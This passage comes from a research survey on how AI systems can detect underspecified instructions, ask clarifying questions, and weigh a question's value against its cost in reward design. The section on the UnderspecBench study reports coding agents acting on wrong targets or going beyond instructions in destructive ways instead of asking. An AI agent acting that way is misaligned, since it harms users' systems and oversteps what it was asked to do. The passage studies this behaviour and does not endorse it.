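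But drift isn't always an improvement. Suppose the model extracts three entities, two of which are proper nouns. The output fails a criterion that requires all three to be proper nouns, so training keeps pushing the model to fix the third. If the user relaxes the criterion to require only most of them, the output passes and training stops correcting the error. Relaxing it may be sensible for someone who has to use the model as it is, but it is a poor choice for someone about to train it, because training might get the model to meet the stricter standard. One participant also twice gave an output a bad grade they didn't think it deserved, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A system that accepts every revision could end up training the model to do less than the user originally wanted.

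A separate test suggests that people who have seen the outputs choose useful criteria. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic system, on product descriptions written by a model. EvalGen's four checks, based on criteria the researchers chose, caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while SPADE's nine checks caught 49%. Both systems wrongly failed the same share of good descriptions. On a medical task, both caught 33% of the bad outputs, though EvalGen used fewer checks. Two of the researchers had graded every output, so they knew more about the likely faults than a user who has only written an instruction.

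### Waiting until the answer matters

A system can use information that arrives after work has begun by correcting the reward later, or it can plan for that information from the start. Shah and his co-authors argue for the second approach in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, which he explained on TalkRL.

In reward learning, one module estimates what the person wants, and a second acts on that estimate but can't ask anything further. In assistance, a single system does both. It treats the reward as information that only the person has, and it seeks information whenever this would help it act better. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the formal version, an assistance game, as one in which a user and an assistant share a reward function but the assistant can't observe the user's goal.

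In one of Shah's examples, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. Suppose Alice gets home at six, and that making the crust takes an hour and filling and baking the pie takes another. A robot that must learn the whole reward before it acts serves the pie at eight. A robot that guesses the filling and starts at five serves it at seven, but if the three fillings are equally likely, it makes the wrong pie two times out of three. An assistive robot makes the crust at five, asks Alice about the filling at six and serves the right pie at seven.

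The assistive robot can also leave out questions that will probably never matter. Shah imagines a new household robot that has to learn its owner's preferences before it starts work. It sensibly asks when they like to have dinner, but then asks what colour they would paint the house and where they would want to hide if aliens invaded. All three answers are part of the owner's true reward, and a module that only learns rewards cannot predict which situations will come up. A robot that also plans its actions can predict that an alien invasion is unlikely and put off that question until aliens are on their way. It can also learn by watching. If someone starts to collect ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl without asking.

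A model that has to settle the entire reward before training is like the robot that asks about aliens. Text2Reward's loop avoids this, but it isn't assistance in Shah's sense. Shah also considered a system that alternates between the two modules, learning the reward for ten steps, then acting for ten, and so on. He argues that this doesn't work because the modules still don't share information. Text2Reward alternates in much the same way. During each run, the training algorithm maximises the current reward as if no comment would follow.

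An assistive version would look for work that is needed whatever the user's answer, like the pie crust. If the instruction is "clean up the desk", the robot has to pick up objects whether the user wants them in a drawer, in a pile or in the bin. It could train that skill first and wait to ask where the objects should go until the answer affects what it learns next.

Shah acknowledges that this case for assistance concerns ideal agents. Such an agent has to keep a probability for every reward the person might have and update all of them as it watches, which takes far too much computation in realistic settings. Laidlaw and colleagues note that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings, partly because the assistant also needs an accurate model of how people behave. More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and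 colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the person and the assistant interact repeatedly.

### How quickly an answer loses its value

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how long AI agents carrying out long tasks can safely wait before asking a clarifying question. It used 84 tasks with some necessary information removed: the goal (what to deliver), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or limit) or the context. The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software.

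In this experiment, the researchers inserted the missing information as a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask questions. The researchers first counted how many actions each model took with the complete instruction, then inserted the message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. Each model had three attempts per condition, and the scores below are the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

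| Benchmark and missing information | Complete instruction | Answer at 10% | Answer at 50% | Answer at 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

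On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as having it from the start, but learning it at 30% brought the score down to 0.50. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually. One task asked for data in a format suitable for spreadsheets. The user wanted CSV, but without further guidance the models produced JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. When told halfway through, two of three models had to discard several actions and start again. By contrast, an agent that didn't know which database table held the customer records could find it by looking around.

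Gulati and colleagues write in their abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Their SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, since even an answer 90% of the way through clearly beat no answer for goals, inputs and constraints. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so minor differences between columns mean little. The other results are less informative about timing. Models rarely succeeded on TheAgentCompany even with complete instructions, knowing the constraints made no difference on MCP-Atlas, and there were too few cases of missing context to judge.

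The researchers explain the loss of value by commitment:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value of the same answer at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is defined as the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. The formula makes more sense if C(t) is instead the share of the whole task that the agent can no longer change. Under the stated definition, if the goal influenced every action from the start, C would equal 1 immediately and even an early answer would be worthless, which contradicts the score of 0.78.

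In a separate experiment with 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, three models were told in the prompt that information might be missing, and they could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On MCP-Atlas, a question about the goal at those points would have come too late to help much.

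An ambiguity in a reward resembles a missing goal because it affects all of the training. Text2Reward's users comment only after a run has finished, which is later than any answer in these experiments. But Text2Reward then trains a new policy on the rewritten reward, whereas the agents in the experiments had to carry on from a half-finished task. A late comment can therefore still lead to the right final behaviour, though the delay uses more computing time and tries the user's patience.

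### What late correction wastes or misses

Those who would ask first reply that training time adds up. Xie and colleagues needed about half an hour of training per task on one set of robot tasks and between half an hour and ten hours on another. With two rounds of correction, the slowest tasks would need three runs, taking up to 30 hours. A wasted run with a large language model could cost far more.

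Starting again also works only if the first attempt did no lasting damage. A robot that pries cabinets open does no harm in a simulation but may splinter a real door, and an agent that learns by handling a user's real files might delete some before the user sees any video.

The user may not notice the fault, either. Five of the nine participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues didn't trust some of their own grades, because an automatic check could judge criteria such as word count better than they could. Three found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind while grading. Users probably have similar difficulties judging videos of robots when the fault is a matter of degree, such as a cup that passes slightly too close to a laptop.

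Some faults don't appear in the video. A reward that ignores lava looks fine on every map without lava. Asking first has the same weakness unless the model's questions happen to cover lava. A mistaken trade-off can be just as hard to see. If the owner of the delivery robots watches seven deliveries and no collisions, nothing looks wrong, even if the owner would have preferred ten deliveries with one collision. A question has an advantage here because it can show the user the alternative.

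### Showing behaviour before training

Some of these drawbacks disappear if the user sees examples of behaviour before the training run. Xie and colleagues similarly propose checking what reward code means before training on it. For the Ant, a program could place the simulated body in a few poses and show the user the reward for each one. If the user wanted the Ant on its belly and saw that the upside-down pose scored higher, the mistake would be obvious. For the stacking task, the user could compare the rewards for two pictures of a stacked cube, one with the gripper closed around it and one with the gripper open, to see how much credit the robot gets for letting go.

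Correcting a reward from behaviour is even easier when the reward is a rubric, because the model can write sample responses straight away. One participant in the EvalGen study thought the tool should make everyone look at at least 20 examples before choosing criteria. The two participants who graded responses first found it very useful, and one discovered rules that were missing from the prompt.

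Ordinary examples may not expose the problem, so He and Dragan's method looks for environments likely to be edge cases for the current reward and shows them to the designer during development. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly.

Examples from before training can't show everything that training will produce. For example, a user who read only the medical answers from before training would have had little reason to ask for a length limit. Checking new examples partway through the run could catch behaviour that emerges during training. Xie and colleagues also suggest modifying the reward during training, which would let the user's comment take effect without a new run.

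## Whether language models notice that an instruction is underspecified

Showing the user two poses of the Ant before training, or asking in words which one they want, helps only if the system identifies the pose as possibly ambiguous. A model that interprets "control the Ant to lie down" in only one way will write R_belly or R_back without a clarifying question.

A model needs three abilities to ask good clarifying questions. When told to look for ambiguity, it must recognize that the instruction leaves the Ant's orientation open. When told only to write a reward, it must stop and ask without a reminder. It must also ask about orientation rather than a less important detail, such as how fast the Ant should lie down. A model can have the first ability without the other two, so the answer to whether models notice ambiguity depends heavily on which ability a researcher measures.

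### How a detection test works

Researchers usually test whether a model notices missing information by taking complete instructions, removing details from some of them, and recording which ones they changed. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, did this with two existing simulations. In a simulated online shop, Matsnev removed words such as "black" or "leather" from half of the requests, leaving only the type of product and the price limit. In a simulated household, half of the instructions lacked either the object or its destination and read something like "put a mug somewhere". A hidden label marks each incomplete instruction. If the agent asks for clarification on one of these, it receives the full version and carries on.

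The untouched half serves as a control, because otherwise a model that asked about everything would get a perfect score. A model can miss a case by treating an underspecified instruction as clear, or raise a false alarm by treating a clear instruction as underspecified. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) told models to judge whether trivia questions were ambiguous. The counts below are for GPT-4.1 and come from the percentages they reported.

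| | 575 ambiguous questions | 425 clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 says "ambiguous" | 434 correct | 220 false alarms |
| GPT-4.1 says "unambiguous" | 141 missed cases | 205 correct |

GPT-4.1 caught 434 of the 575 ambiguous questions, a recall of 0.75, and 434 of the 654 questions it flagged were ambiguous, a precision of 0.66. Its F1, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.71. A program that flagged every question would have a higher F1 of 0.73, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.575. F1 gives no credit for leaving clear questions unflagged, so it overrates a model that flags too many. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask, instead reports that its agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and made the right decision on 83.95% of vague and clear instructions together.

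The labels can also be wrong, because removing a colour from an instruction leaves no real gap if the user would accept any colour or the agent can look up the answer. To guard against this, *EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) started with 792 candidate versions of office tasks and checked whether an agent could still infer each missing fact and whether a different value would change the right result. Human experts then rejected versions that no real user would write, which left 232.

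Controls have the opposite problem, since a supposedly clear instruction may contain an unnoticed gap. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, found that 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE had underspecified prompts, even though the benchmark's authors had written and reviewed the prompts themselves. If such a task were used as a control, a model that noticed the gap would be penalized for a false alarm.

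### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

Early results were poor even when models were told what to look for. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) collected about 12,000 queries in eight categories, including unfamiliar names, contradictions and pronouns with no referent ("When did he land on the moon?"). ChatGPT, the best of the five models tested, identified ambiguity with an average accuracy of 54%, hardly better than a coin toss. The smaller models labelled most queries ambiguous, including the clear ones.

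Su and Cardie tested whether models act on the ambiguity they recognise. They drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search queries for which annotators had listed the possible readings. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. The 575 ambiguous questions averaged 4.3 readings each. Ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous. They also answered each question separately, without being prompted about ambiguity. Another model, GPT-5-nano, then checked each answer for a clarifying question. The table shows six of the ten models.

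| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked: ambiguous questions | Asked: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

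The models judged questions ambiguous far more often than they asked for clarification. GPT-4.1 called 434 of the ambiguous questions ambiguous but asked for clarification on only 2 of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rate of asking about ambiguous questions, at 4.9%, but it asked about clear questions slightly more often.

The first two columns weaken the "knowing" half of the title, because they show that the models detected ambiguity much less reliably than their recall suggests. Qwen2.5-14B called 69.7% of ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68.2% of clear ones, so its answers barely distinguished the two groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated them best, with a difference of only 24 percentage points. GPT-4.1 also called about half of the rewritten questions ambiguous, although annotators had written each of those to have a single reading.

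The models asked for clarification even less often when given extra context. When Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on only 2.4% of them, down from 4.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 0.3%, down from 2.3%. GPT-4o also recognised fewer of them as ambiguous, 62.4% instead of 80.3%. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. Something similar could happen with generated rewards, because a prompt for reward code typically describes the robot and its surroundings in detail. That detail may make the request look complete even though it omits which way up the user wants the Ant.

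The models' explanations of ambiguity also differed from people's. They cited names shared by several people or things too often, and unclear scope too rarely. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" has unclear scope because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle.

These asking rates don't reliably predict how often models will ask when generating rewards. The newest models in the main comparison date from early 2025, and a guess at a trivia question does little harm because the user can ask again. Counting only questions also misses other useful replies. *AgentHabit* (2026) distinguishes agents that point out the assumption they are proceeding on from agents that don't. If a model writes R_belly and notes that it has assumed the Ant should lie on its belly, the user can correct it before training even though it didn't ask a question.

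### When a wrong guess does damage

Models might be expected to ask more when mistakes are expensive. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this with UnderspecBench, which covers 69 families of routine software-operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. Each family is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. The environment and the correct action stay the same within a family, but the instruction varies in three ways:

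- how clearly it states the intended action (four levels)
- how precisely it identifies the target, from a full name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects (four levels)
- whether a mistake would stay contained or could spread through a shared or live system and be impossible to undo (two levels).

This makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the right object, changed a wrong one, or done something broader or more destructive than necessary. The agents combined three models with three harnesses, the software that runs a model's commands. The percentages below are of all runs, and the remaining runs mostly ended in plans, dry runs or unfinished work.

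| Model and harness | Right action only | Wrong target or too far | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

The abstract gives a higher range for violations, 55.8% to 67.8%, because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted. By either measure, every agent overstepped more often than it got the task exactly right.

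Vagueness about the target caused the most errors. When the instruction named the target in full, agents took only the right action in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted, compared with 8.6% when the reference was vaguest. The share of these runs in which they acted on a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, reducing the share of correct runs from 50.9% to 29.4%. Even when the target was fully named, agents went beyond the instruction in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted.

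Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues point out that two levels of possible damage give a weaker contrast than four, but the effect was close to zero for all five agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked a little more often when the stakes were higher (47.1% against 42.0%). If models that write rewards behave the same way, they won't ask more often before an expensive training run than before a cheap one unless told to.

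Agents also asked about some gaps more readily than others. They asked more often as the target became vaguer. As the intended action became less clear, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30.2%, 33.9% and then 63.1% of runs, but in only 49.6% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can see and list the candidates, whereas a vague intention leaves it without a specific question. By that reasoning, a model would more readily ask whether the Ant should lie on its belly or its back than how many deliveries a collision should cancel.

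The harness also affects how often a model asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it tended to stop after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues guess that Codex has a more prominent tool for asking the user. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which paired five models with four harnesses, requests for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models. All the agents in UnderspecBench ran in a fully autonomous mode with no confirmation of individual actions, which may discourage questions. A low asking rate therefore partly reflects design choices that developers can change.

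### What the newest models ask about

The evidence on models from late 2026 is mixed. Xu and colleagues let nine models question a simulated user. On the easier tasks, the models requested almost no information when the instructions were complete and an average of 1.4 items when something was missing, redundant or contradictory. This is a clear improvement on the trivia results. But in failed runs, all nine models requested fewer items on average than the task required.

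On the flawed versions of the easier tasks, 22.7% of correct results were lucky, because the agent had either guessed what the user wanted or skipped a relevant file. Someone looking only at the success rate would take these results as evidence that the agent had understood the request.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had a language model rewrite 74 browser tasks in the words of 44 simulated users, often leaving out requirements. Agents could ask up to five questions per task. Nine models met an average of 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the rewritten ones. On information-gathering tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked questions in more than 5% of cases.

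Of the 609 questions, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated. Some of that 53% may have been sensible checks before a purchase or a message, but they could not supply missing information. Li, Cao and colleagues also forced GPT-6 Astra to ask a question, but this did not recover the lost performance. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent worked on a requirement the user had mentioned but got it wrong, so missing information was not the main cause of the loss.

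Poorly targeted questions are an old problem. In *CLAMBER*, human raters found only about half of ChatGPT's clarifying questions helpful. Among the unhelpful questions about queries that lacked a detail such as a time or place, about 52% asked about the wrong aspect. The two tests are too different to show a trend, but asking more often is not enough in either.

### Doubt about the meaning and doubt about the task

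A natural way to decide when to ask is to have the model report how confident it is and ask whenever the number is low. The trouble is that a model can be unsure for two reasons. Suppose a reward succeeds only if the model has understood the user and has also written code that works:

probability of success = P(right reading) × P(code works)

A model's overall confidence in a reward is the probability that it has understood the instruction times the probability that its code will work. For "control the Ant to lie down", a model might be certain of its code but evenly split on whether the Ant should lie on its belly or its back, which gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. For "make the Ant do a backflip and land on its feet", it might be certain of the meaning but only half sure of the code, which gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Asking the user a question would raise overall confidence to 1 in the first case but leave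 it at 0.5 in the second, because the user can say which way up the Ant should lie but can't tell the model how to write a reward for a backflip.

Matsnev's method therefore has the model report two numbers at every step, request uncertainty and action confidence. Request uncertainty is 0 when the goal has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 when it leaves open a choice the user probably has a preference about, and 1 when critical details are missing. Action confidence is the model's estimate of how likely its next action is to help. The model must ask if request uncertainty reaches 0.5, however confident it is in the action. The comparison below is with a version that reports a single confidence score and was also allowed to ask.

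| Model | Shop: F1 with one score | Shop: F1 with two | Household: F1 with one score | Household: F1 with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

Separating the two kinds of doubt improved F1 in nine of ten cases, often by a lot. But half of the instructions were incomplete, so an agent that always asked would have an F1 of about 0.67, and only three of the ten scores in the two-number columns are clearly above that. GPT-5.1 did better in the household than its F1 implies, since 94% of its questions there were justified. It still missed about half of the incomplete instructions.

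In the shop, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B asked clarifying questions about complete requests roughly three times as often as about incomplete ones. This may be because a request for a specific colour and material is harder to fulfil, and the models still confused a difficult search with an unclear request.

The threshold matters here, as it did in PLGA. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of incomplete household instructions that GPT-5.1 caught fell from 48% to 4%. Reporting two scores instead of one also lowered task success slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0% averaged over all models and benchmarks. In some failed runs, the model had spent most of its reasoning on whether the goal was clear. The models were overconfident about their actions throughout.

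Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, estimate ambiguity from what a model does, without asking it for a number. They begin with the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?". The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The question therefore has two answers in the world, but a model that has heard of only one film has only one answer to give. They call the first world ambiguity and the second model ambiguity. Their method, CircleClar, estimates the second:

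1. The model lists all plausible answers to the question, several times over.
2. For each answer, it rewrites the question so that only this answer would be correct, for instance by adding "1967 animated film".
3. It answers the rewritten question several times.
4. The method keeps the original answer if the model returns to it reliably.

If two or more answers pass the check, the model should ask which reading the user means. If only one passes, it should give that answer, and if none does, it should say that it doesn't know. The check separates an unclear question from a lack of knowledge, both of which make a model's answers vary when it simply responds several times.

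On AmbigQA, CircleClar's check helped weaker models most. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the F1 between the answers CircleClar kept and those the model could really give was 46.3, compared with 24.5 when the model listed its answers once. For GPT-5.5, a stronger model, the figures were 49.3 and 46.9, so its plain list was nearly as good. CircleClar was also the best method overall for deciding whether to answer, ask or abstain. Most other methods were close to chance at detecting model ambiguity.

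The same loop could work for rewards. A model could write several rewards for the Ant, describe the reading behind each, and then rewrite each reward from its description alone. If it reliably reproduced both R_belly and R_back, it would have found two readings and a reason to ask. But world ambiguity is what matters to the user, and this loop can't find a reading the model doesn't generate, such as tidying only the cables on the desk.

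### Why a confident guess wins in training

If models often notice that a question has several readings, they must have learned not to mention it. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this comes from the way developers collect human preferences. Raters usually compare candidates for only the next reply in a conversation. Suppose six of ten raters read an ambiguous request one way and four read it the other way. A confident answer to the first reading satisfies six of them immediately, while a clarifying question has not yet satisfied anyone. Training on these ratings makes the model more likely to guess. If the raters could answer the question and see the following reply, all ten might be satisfied, and they would rate the clarifying question higher.

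Their remedy is to score a clarifying question by the answers it leads to. For each reading of a query, a simulated user answers the question, and the model then gives its final answer. The score is the share of simulated users who receive the answer they wanted. Direct answers are scored the same way, and they win ties so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly. The researchers trained three small models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, to favour the higher-scoring responses.

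Three models that always asked a question were scored against the answers users wanted. Trained this way, they reached F1 scores of 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9, compared with 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5 when trained with a standard reward model that rated single replies. For Llama 3, the standard ratings made the questions slightly worse than before preference training, which fits the proposed explanation. This doesn't prove that single-reply ratings caused commercial models not to ask clarifying questions, and the researchers describe that idea as speculation.

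Part of the improvement must have another source, because Llama 2's score on clear questions also rose, from 31.0 before preference training to 38.3 after. GPT-4 simulated the user in the evaluation and knew the right answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still include hints.

The models learned much less about when to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could either answer or ask agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same asking rate. A separate classifier agreed 59.0% of the time. The trained model was better at identifying clear questions that it could answer correctly (61.9%, compared with 55.4% for random choices).

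A model that never asks questions is also hard to train to ask good ones, because there are no questions to score. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* therefore includes a separate bonus for asking.

### Gaps in an instruction for a reward

None of these tests has a model write a reward. The closest case is the savings question in *RubricBench*, where the model that wrote the rubric evidently did not treat the missing interest rate as a problem. Zhang and colleagues give it as an example but did not measure how often this happens. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) catalogues the same fault, in which a rubric assumes context missing from the prompt and scores accordingly. The catalogue helps to find such faults afterwards, but it doesn't measure whether the model could have noticed the gap while writing the rubric.

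*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tests a way to find and repair vague criteria automatically. Several judge models apply a rubric, and an editor model makes the criteria they disagree on more precise. After the edits, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with humans. Disagreement between judges may well be a good sign of ambiguity, but the editor resolves it without asking anyone what was meant. If the judges disagreed about whether an upside-down Ant counts as "lying down", changing the criterion to "lying on its belly" would make them agree but produce the wrong reward for every user who wanted the Ant on its back.

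Results from trivia, shopping and software tasks may not apply to rewards, because those tests usually leave out a single fact, such as a year, a colour or the name of a branch. A reward can also lack a fact, but it often lacks a weight, and UnderspecBench's results suggest that models have more trouble asking about something they can't present as a list of candidates.

Every instruction for a reward leaves some details open, such as the weights in the cube-lifting task. A model that asked about all of them would be useless, so it has to recognise which ones would change the trained behaviour in a way the user cares about. A direct test would start from instructions with a known true reward and remove one detail from each. The missing detail would affect what the robot learns in half of the instructions but not in the other half. The model could then either ask a question or write the reward,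 and the regret after training would measure how much true reward was lost when it failed to ask about a detail that mattered.

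## When a question is worth its cost to the user

A detail can matter to the user and still not be worth asking about. If nine in ten users want the Ant on its belly and a new training run takes two minutes, most people would rather see a result than answer a question. Whether to ask depends on how much the question burdens the user and how much the answer is likely to improve the outcome.

### What a question costs

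Reading a question and deciding on an answer takes time and mental effort. It also interrupts whatever else the user was doing, which they then have to resume, and the agent may sit idle until they reply. Users find it irritating to be asked something they have already answered or that the agent could have looked up. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) also raise privacy concerns in *Value of Information*, since the agent may ask for medical symptoms or other details that the user would rather not share.

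Sometimes a question spares the user harder work, such as writing a prompt (in the GATE study) or editing a list of features (in the PLGA study).

The costs of a question can vary separately. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes them in a mathematical model of one person overseeing several AI agents. Notifying the person has a cost, even if the agent later withdraws the question. Answering has another, and each period a task remains unfinished adds a cost that depends on the task's urgency. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the person can answer while the agent carries on. The desk-clearing robot that practises picking things up first would lose almost nothing from the delay.

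The agents in this model can also look for the answer in old records. If the answer is in the records with probability p, and a single search finds it with probability α when it is there, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

If p and α are both 0.5, the first search has a 25% chance of finding the answer. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance. Each failure makes it more likely that only the user knows the answer, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

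When there are several agents, one agent's question may also delay another's. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking that scores each task separately is always optimal. Their policy, which estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average in 864 simulated cases, and its costs were 18% to 31% lower than those of three standard rules. They assume that the costs and probabilities are known and that every answer is correct, which is optimistic when a user is describing a reward.

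### The value of an answer

Decision theory has a standard way to put a figure on the benefit:

value of information = expected payoff of the best action after the answer − expected payoff of the best action now

The system should ask if this value exceeds the cost of the question. Both have to be in the same units.

Suppose that for "control the Ant to lie down", a reward based on the right reading is worth 1 to the user, a reward based on the wrong reading is worth 0, and the model gives the belly reading a probability of 0.7. If the model guesses, it writes R_belly, and its expected payoff is 0.70. If it asks and the user always answers correctly, the payoff is 1, so the answer is worth 0.30. The question is therefore worth asking if its cost to the user is less than 0.30.

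Users sometimes give the wrong answer. If they do so 10% of the time, whichever pose they want, a model that follows the answer is right 90% of the time, compared with 70% for guessing, so the answer is worth 0.20. In the earlier example with two clips, users picked the wrong clip 12% of the time, which makes their choice worth about 0.18. At an error rate of 30%, a model that follows the answer is right no more often than one that guesses, so the answer is worth nothing.

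Above 30%, a model that simply followed the answer would do worse than one that never asked. It should combine the answer with its prior belief, which here means keeping the belly. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that must distinguish real changes in a user's preferences from tampering with the agents' memory, analyses a similar question with a fixed cost and a fixed error rate. It also finds that combining the answer with prior evidence can beat following the answer alone. The analysis isn't meant as evidence of how accurate people's answers are.

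Value of information differs from information gain, the reduction in uncertainty that several methods in earlier sections maximise. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to the user wanting the Ant to fold its front legs first and its back legs first, but the reward it plans to write ignores the order. The answer would provide a full bit of information but would not change the reward. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more generally that an answer has no positive value if it does not change the agent's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of its later actions. Under Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule, which counts bits, the model could still ask about the legs.

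### Asking now or correcting later

The comparison so far assumes that a wrong guess is final. Guessing becomes more attractive if the user can review the trained Ant and have it retrained. Suppose reviewing the result costs 0.02 and retraining costs 0.5, half the value of getting the right behaviour. The user always reviews the result and has a 30% chance of needing the retraining, so the expected cost of guessing is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.17. Asking first is better if the question costs less than 0.17 and the answer is reliable. The next table gives the expected loss for each option, where c is the cost of the question.

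| Course of action | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Guess and never check | 0.30 |
| Guess, review, retrain if wrong | 0.17 |
| Ask, with perfect answers | c |
| Ask, with 10% wrong answers, and never check | c + 0.10 |
| Ask, with 10% wrong answers, then review and retrain if wrong | c + 0.07 |

If answers are wrong 10% of the time, the best plan is to ask and also review the result, and a question is worth asking if it costs less than 0.10.

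The result depends most on the cost of retraining. For a rubric that the model can rewrite and test on a few sample responses, a correction might cost 0.05 instead of 0.5. The expected cost of guessing and correcting then drops to 0.035, and few questions have a lower cost than that. But the calculation assumes that the user notices every error. If the user overlooks one wrong pose in five, the expected cost of guessing rises from 0.17 to 0.20. It would rise further for faults harder to see than an upside-down Ant, such as a missing lava penalty.

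Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into an assistant called REVOIR. A language model proposes several things the user may have meant and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates asking a question, getting an answer and acting, as well as acting at once and, where the setting allows it, being corrected and acting again. It subtracts penalties from both options for the user having to read a question, write an answer or receive the wrong action, then picks the better option. The user can set these penalties.

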